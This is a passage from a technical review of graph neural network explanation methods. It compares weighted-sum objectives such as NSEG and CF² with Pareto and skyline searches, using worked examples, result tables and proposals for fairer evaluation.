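Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, define a score that would distinguish these cases. It is the probability that the GNN both makes the original prediction with the explanation and makes a different one without it. This is a single probability, so its definition needs no weight. They call their method NSEG, for Necessary and Sufficient Explanation for GNN.

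They cannot generally calculate this probability exactly, because the GNN's outputs show how likely each condition is but not how often both hold at once. NSEG therefore maximizes a lower bound:

P(sufficient) + P(necessary) − 1, or 0 if this is negative.

For example, if an explanation is sufficient with probability 0.8 and necessary with probability 0.7, the conditions fail with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that at least one fails is therefore at most 0.5, so both hold with probability at least 0.5.

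When the bound is positive, it ranks explanations by the sum of the two probabilities, weighted equally. An explanation with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 gets the same 0.5 as one with 0.75 and 0.75, so a gain on one quality fully offsets an equal loss on the other. Cai and colleagues also prove that the bound is exact if the explanation never changes the prediction when its absence preserves it. The joint probability then equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 1. The equal weights follow from the definition rather than from someone's preference, but they still allow one quality to compensate for the other.

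A similar calculation selects C in the running example. Suppose there are two fields, and each counterfactual subgraph removes one node and worsens the match. The table converts ν and |μ| into probabilities of databases, using 0.90 for the full graph.

| Candidate | Probability on the explanation | Probability after the removal | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
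| C | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

For A, the lower bound is 0.85 + (1 − 0.72) − 1 = 0.13, which is the fall in probability caused by the removal. C scores highest because it has the largest fall, although it reproduces the full-graph prediction worst. NSEG itself tests necessity on randomly altered versions of the rest of the graph, so it could choose a different explanation.

NSEG's lower bound settles the balance between sufficiency and necessity, but not between quality and size. Its search also uses weights that the definition does not require, which apply to penalties for large explanations and for mask values between 0 and 1. There are two weights when the method selects only edges and four when it also selects node features. Cai and colleagues changed them between datasets, and the weight on the number of edges ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01.

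The test results are mixed. Cai and colleagues scored methods with the same kind of harmonic mean that Tan and colleagues used. For explanations that either include or exclude each edge, the edge-only version of NSEG scored 87 on BA-Shapes, compared with 44 for CF². On Tree-Cycles, NSEG scored 39, CF² scored 43, and a variant of NSEG that optimized only necessity scored 65. Cai and colleagues suggest that turning the fractional mask values into yes-or-no choices reduced necessity on this dataset.

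The comparison with CF² also depends on the set-up. On BA-Shapes, Cai and colleagues found that 99 per cent of CF²'s explanations were necessary and 28 per cent were sufficient, whereas Tan and colleagues had reported 77 per cent necessary and 68 per cent sufficient. Differences this large make it hard to attribute NSEG's advantage to the joint probability.

### A common unit

NSEG can add its two terms without a chosen weight because both are probabilities. More generally, two objectives with a common unit need no conversion rate. Simulatability and counterfactual relevance almost share a unit, since ν is in nats and |μ| is in nats per removed element. If |μ| measured the total change instead of the change per element, both would be in nats and could be added directly. If each candidate removes one node, adding them is the same as setting λ to 1, and C wins.

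But a common unit does not make two quantities equally important. The distances from a flat to the office and to the sea are both in kilometres, yet few people care about them equally. A weight is unnecessary only if both quantities contribute to a single total that the user wants to minimize or maximize.

Description length adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed to correct its errors. Measuring both in bits could replace the weight between size and accuracy. For example, naming one paper out of 64 takes 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using the wrong probabilities. If the full graph gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the explanation gives (0.8, 0.2), encoding takes about 0.053 extra bits per outcome.

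Suppose adding one more paper to the explanation would make the match perfect. Naming the paper takes 6 bits and shortens the encoding of each outcome by 0.053 bits, so including it reduces the total length only after about 113 uses. For a single use, the shortest description would leave the paper out. The user has to specify the number of uses instead of a weight, which has the same effect. It is also unclear how to express counterfactual relevance in these bits, because including a part whose removal changes the prediction does not necessarily shorten the description.

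## Do Pareto methods find better explanations than weighted sums in tests?

The simplest way to compare a weighted sum with a Pareto search would be to run both on the same candidates. Liu and colleagues argue against the weighted sum ν + λ|μ| but did not test it. They compared GNN-MOExp with eight other methods on nine datasets, and none of the eight maximized that sum.

### GNN-MOExp against eight other methods

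Six of the eight methods score every edge near the target and build an explanation by adding the highest-scoring adjacent edges until it has four nodes. They differ in where the scores come from:

- random numbers
- the similarity of the two nodes' positions in the network
- gradients
- the attention that a second type of GNN pays to each neighbour
- GNNExplainer
- PGExplainer

The other two are Shapley, which selects for counterfactual relevance, and the balanced variant of GNN-MOExp.

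The table gives GNN-MOExp's average ν, which was the best of any method on every dataset, and compares the methods' average |μ|. "Best of the other five" is the highest value among the edge-scoring methods, excluding the gradient method.

| Dataset | GNN-MOExp, ν | GNN-MOExp, absolute μ | Shapley | Gradient | Balanced variant | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −0.049 | 0.467 | 0.615 | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.260 |
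| Citeseer | −0.039 | 0.159 | 0.178 | 0.116 | 0.156 | 0.116 |
| PubMed | −0.010 | 0.248 | 0.330 | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.129 |
| Musae-Facebook | −0.199 | 0.806 | 0.696 | 0.438 | 1.260 | 0.653 |
| Musae-Github | −0.005 | 0.213 | 0.247 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 0.126 |
| Amazon-Computer | −0.031 | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.258 | 0.312 | 0.095 |
| Amazon-Photo | −0.034 | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.315 | 0.377 | 0.132 |
| Coauthor-Computer | −0.038 | 0.263 | 0.268 | 0.568 | 0.457 | 0.214 |
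| Coauthor-Physics | −0.035 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.534 | 0.367 | 0.167 |

On these averages, GNN-MOExp dominates five of the eight other methods on every dataset. It also dominates the gradient method on four datasets, and Shapley and the balanced variant on three each. In total, it dominates in 55 of the 72 comparisons. In the remaining 17, it has better simulatability but lower counterfactual relevance.

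Some of these trade-offs are large. On Coauthor-Computer, a network of researchers who have written papers together, the gradient method has more than twice the counterfactual relevance of GNN-MOExp, but its average ν is −0.745. If there are two fields and the full graph gives one of them a probability of 0.90, a ν of −0.745 means the explanation gives it about 0.54. GNN-MOExp's average ν of −0.038 corresponds to about 0.83.

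### How strong are the other methods?

Surprisingly, random edges beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on both measures on Cora, Citeseer and the two Amazon networks. On Cora, random edges had an average ν of −0.196 and an average |μ| of 0.240, compared with −0.213 and 0.225 for GNNExplainer and −0.272 and 0.217 for PGExplainer. This may be because the two methods rate each edge as part of a larger explanation, whereas an explanation here could keep only three edges. Dominating these two methods is weak evidence for Pareto selection, since edges picked at random sometimes dominated them too.

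GNN-MOExp also has an advantage unrelated to the Pareto front. It calculates ν and |μ| for every small subgraph and uses them to choose an explanation, while the edge-scoring methods choose theirs without calculating either. A search that examined every subgraph and maximized ν + λ|μ| would have the same advantage, so the results do not show how much of GNN-MOExp's lead comes from its selection rule.

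The comparison with Shapley does not settle the question either, because Shapley must have considered fewer candidates or used a somewhat different criterion. GNN-MOExp beat it on counterfactual relevance on three datasets, which would have been impossible if Shapley had chosen the highest |μ| among the same candidates.

### What could the missing comparison have shown?

No comparison of averages could have shown GNN-MOExp dominating an exhaustive weighted sum, whatever positive λ the weighted sum used. By definition, an exhaustive weighted sum has an average score at least as high as that of any other rule that chooses from the same candidates. If GNN-MOExp had been at least as good on both averages and better on one, its average score would have been higher, which would contradict this.

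A sweep over λ would do even better on averages. As λ rises, papers switch explanations at different values of λ, so the averages over Cora's roughly 810 test papers move in small steps. At some λ, the weighted sum would match or beat both of GNN-MOExp's averages, to within about one step.

A comparison could favour GNN-MOExp only if it counted individual explanations. For example, suppose every paper has the candidates A, B and C, and readers require a ν of at least −0.15 and a |μ| of at least 0.30. A rule that always chooses B satisfies every reader, while a weighted sum satisfies none.

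### Do the explanations change when the model does?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their explanations change when the reasons for a prediction change and stay the same otherwise. They altered the GNN's predictions either by sending the target an extra message from another node or by randomly changing the last layer's parameters. They then measured how many nodes the old and new explanations shared. For example, two four-node explanations that share three nodes contain five different nodes in total, two of which appear in only one explanation, so the distance between them is 2/5, or 0.4.

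The explanations changed more when the predicted class changed. When it stayed the same, changing the parameters had little effect on the explanations. Extra messages had a larger effect but altered fewer than two edges on average.

This experiment included no other methods. Liu and colleagues use a theoretical example to compare GNN-MOExp with gradient methods. In the example, two neighbours send messages that cancel out. If both messages change but still cancel, the prediction stays the same, yet a gradient method may start to include one of the neighbours in its explanation. GNN-MOExp avoids this mistake in the example because it runs the model on whole subgraphs. A weighted sum applied to the same subgraphs should avoid it too.

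### What can a weighted sum achieve?

CF², which minimizes a weighted loss, also has good results. Tan and colleagues compared it with GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer and Gem, which each use only one kind of reasoning. The table gives the percentages of CF²'s explanations that were sufficient and that were necessary, the harmonic mean of the two, and the highest harmonic mean among the other three methods.

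| Dataset | Sufficient | Necessary | Harmonic mean | Best other harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 68.2 | 76.7 | 72.1 | 56.5 |
| Tree-Cycles | 81.9 | 100 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mutag₀ | 100 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 82.7 |
| NCI1 | 63.8 | 100 | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| Citeseer, edges | 94.5 | 71.0 | 81.1 | 76.6 |
| Citeseer, features | 95.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 83.3 |

The last figure corrects an apparent error. For explanations made of Citeseer features, Tan and colleagues report that 99.5 per cent of GNNExplainer's explanations were sufficient and 71.6 per cent were necessary, but give the harmonic mean as 72.8 when it should be 83.3. CF² still leads, but by 0.3 points instead of the 2.5 points that the published figures imply.

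CF² had the highest sufficiency in five of the six tests and the highest necessity in all six, although every method tied at 100 per cent necessity on Tree-Cycles. Explanation size accounts for some of this, because a larger explanation can more easily reproduce a prediction. On Mutag₀, CF²'s explanations averaged about 15 edges and CF-GNNExplainer's about 8. But on Citeseer, CF² used 3.2 edges and still beat GNNExplainer and Gem, which used five.

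CF² optimizes sufficiency and necessity, so a good result on those measures is unsurprising. Three of the datasets have known correct explanations, which allow a more independent test. CF² had the highest F₁ score on all three: 66.6 against 64.2 for the next best method on BA-Shapes, 75.7 against 68.1 on Tree-Cycles, and 72.6 against 68.9 on Mutag₀. It led on the first two even though Tan and colleagues gave GNNExplainer and Gem an advantage there by setting the size of those methods' explanations to that of the correct answer.

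These results are good evidence that a weighted sum of two qualities can beat methods that pursue only one. Tan and colleagues did not include a Pareto method, so their study, like that of Liu and colleagues, does not compare Pareto methods with weighted sums. Liu and colleagues also did not test GNN-MOExp against known correct explanations.

### The skyline comparison

Qiu and colleagues tested both kinds of method, comparing their skyline search with CF², GNN-MOExp, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They report that the skyline search's Integrated Preference score on Cora was 2.8 times that of CF².

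The score is the average of the two fidelity measures and conciseness across all the subgraphs a method returns, with each measure scaled so that higher is better. The table gives the Cora results as a share of the skyline search's score.

| Method | Subgraphs returned | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Skyline search | up to 10 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 1 | 0.75 |
| PGExplainer | 1 | 0.66 |
| GNN-MOExp | about 200 at most | 0.56 |
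| CF² | 1 | 0.36 |

Results comparing Pareto methods with other methods are mixed. GNN-MOExp, a Pareto method, scored lower than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Qiu and colleagues describe PGExplainer as combining two measures in a single objective. By that description, GNN-MOExp did worse on this score than one method with a combined objective but better than another.

GNN-MOExp's result is also hard to interpret because its score is evidently an average over all the subgraphs the method lists, not just the one it selects. The list can include explanations that are excellent on one measure but poor on the others, and these lower the average.

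The larger problem is that the Integrated Preference score is a weighted sum with equal weights. A search that maximized this sum would score at least as high as a skyline drawn from the same candidates, because the subgraph with the highest sum always scores at least as high as any set that contains it. In the running example, with both objectives rescaled to a 0 to 1 range, A alone scores 0.50, while the full front of A, B and C scores 0.49.

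CF² lost because its objective differs from the score used to compare the methods. Its penalties disappear once the required lead reaches 0.5, so further improvements in fidelity raise the score without improving CF²'s objective. Its weights also affect the outcome, and Qiu and colleagues do not report trying different values. The result shows that CF², as they ran it, does poorly on an equal average of these three measures, but not that weighted sums do.

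### Scores that reward longer lists

Qiu and colleagues use two other scores, which measure how well a method covers the extremes. The first is inverted generational distance. They pool the subgraphs from all methods, find the best ones on each measure, and calculate how far each method's nearest subgraph is from these best values. The skyline methods had the lowest distance, which is the best score, on every dataset.

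When the objectives conflict, a method that returns one explanation can hardly beat one that returns several on this score. In the running example, A has the best ν and C has the best |μ|. After rescaling, returning only A gives a distance of 0 on ν and 1 on |μ|, for an average of 0.5. Returning all three candidates gives 0, the best possible score. The score measures coverage fairly, but it doesn't measure whether A was a good choice for someone who wanted one explanation.

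The other score, maximum spread, compares a method's best value on each measure with the best value that any method found. On Cora, GNN-MOExp reached at most 3 per cent of the best value on the fidelity measure closest to simulatability. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which its simulatability on Cora was excellent.

The scaling may explain the difference. This fidelity measure is how far the predicted class's probability falls when the GNN is given only the explanation. A smaller fall is better, so Qiu and colleagues had to convert it into a measure where higher is better. If they took the reciprocal, a fall of 0.03 would score about 3 per cent as much as a fall of 0.001, although few readers would care about a gap that small.

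Qiu and colleagues also limited the skyline methods to a single subgraph on Cora. These methods still did better than the others on the Integrated Preference score and inverted generational distance, so their lead does not depend entirely on the number of explanations. But the skyline search selected its subgraph using the same three measures that determined the scores, while CF² did not.

### Hypervolume and a weighted search for counterfactuals

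Hypervolume, the size of the region that the returned candidates dominate, also favours longer lists, because adding a candidate never reduces it. A is the best candidate for a user whose λ is 0.2, but with the reference corner at ν = −1 and |μ| = 0, a weighted sum that returns only A gets 27 per cent of the full front's hypervolume. Sweeping λ adds C and raises this to 96 per cent. Comparing one weighted-sum run with a whole front therefore mostly measures how many candidates each returns.

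De Oliveira and colleagues used hypervolume to compare P²CE, their Pareto search for tabular data, with DiCE, which minimizes a weighted loss. They set DiCE to return four counterfactuals per person, which reduces the advantage of a longer list.

| Dataset and model | DiCE, hypervolume | P²CE, hypervolume | DiCE, seconds | P²CE, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, decision trees | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
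| Taiwan, decision trees | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Adult, decision trees | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 9.32 |
| Taiwan, neural network | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 2.34 |

P²CE's hypervolume was 37 to 83 per cent higher than DiCE's, but another experiment by the same researchers suggests that the weights were not the main cause. That experiment judged each method's counterfactuals only by the average size of the change. P²CE still found smaller changes than DiCE on every dataset and model, even though a single objective involves no trade-off. At least part of the gap must therefore come from how thoroughly each method searches or from DiCE's other aims, which include variety.

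DiCE was also faster in five of the six tests. With the neural network on German Credit, it could have run about 40 times in the time P²CE took. De Oliveira and colleagues did not test how much running DiCE repeatedly with different weights would have narrowed the gap.

P²CE's suggestions were also more realistic. Between 1 and 11 per cent described improbable people, compared with 20 to 93 per cent of DiCE's. This advantage comes from P²CE's explicit check for such cases. MAPOCAM also searches for the Pareto front but lacks this check, and 58 per cent of its suggestions on one test described improbable people.

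### Two searches with the same objectives

A cleaner design changes only how the search combines the objectives. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) comes close to this for predictions about business processes. The researchers define two genetic searches with the same four objectives as Dandl and colleagues' MOC. One adds the objectives together, weighting three of them relative to the fourth, which is reaching the desired prediction. The other keeps them separate and looks for a Pareto front. The researchers note that a search with a single objective may converge faster.

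They also create versions of both searches with rules that respect the order of events. Without these rules, a search might suggest that a bank customer submit documents for a loan application before creating it. Their main conclusion is that the versions with rules produce suggestions that fit the process better, while scoring as well or better on the usual measures of quality. This supports adding the rules to either kind of search, but it does not favour one kind over the other.

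### What would a fair test look like?

For explanations as small as those of Liu and colleagues, a fair test would take little work, because researchers could apply every selection rule to the same table of ν and |μ|. They could vary λ, collect the explanations that the weighted sum selects, and compare them with the same number of explanations from the Pareto front. To compare rules that return one explanation, they could set a minimum for each measure, count how many papers receive an explanation that meets both, and repeat the count with other minimums.

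Tests also need to score explanations with different measures from those used in the search. Datasets with known correct explanations provide one such measure. When methods return several explanations, counting a success if any one is correct would be misleading, because a longer list is more likely to include a correct one. Having each method return the same number of explanations would solve this.

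Computing time matters more for methods that rely on gradient descent, because each new weight requires another run. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the skyline search was on average 9.7 times as fast as CF². Running CF² with ten different weights would therefore take nearly 100 times as long as one skyline search. In the time one skyline search takes, CF² could not complete even one run, which gives the skyline search an advantage on large graphs.

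### Do people understand a model better when they see a front?

None of these scores measures what a reader learns. In Liu et al.'s user study, people rated one explanation at a time, so its results concern single explanations. Qiu et al. and de Oliveira et al. designed methods that return several explanations, but their experiments did not involve readers.

In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, a GNN had labelled a product as "PC Gaming", and GNNExplainer's subgraph showed only that customers bought it together with components. The skyline method returned two subgraphs, one linking the product to components for monitors and the other to accessories for laptops. Qiu and colleagues infer that some buyers want fast monitors and that the product is a gaming laptop that needs frequent maintenance. They consider this explanation more comprehensive, but it rests on their own interpretation of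 the subgraphs. They did not check whether it would help anyone predict how the GNN labels other products.

A prediction test could check this by showing A, B and C to separate groups of readers and the whole front, all three explanations, to another group. Readers of the front might do better only because they had more information, so a further group would need to see three explanations chosen without regard to the front, such as A and two close variants of it. If readers of the front made more correct predictions than this group in the same amount of time, seeing the trade-offs probably helped.
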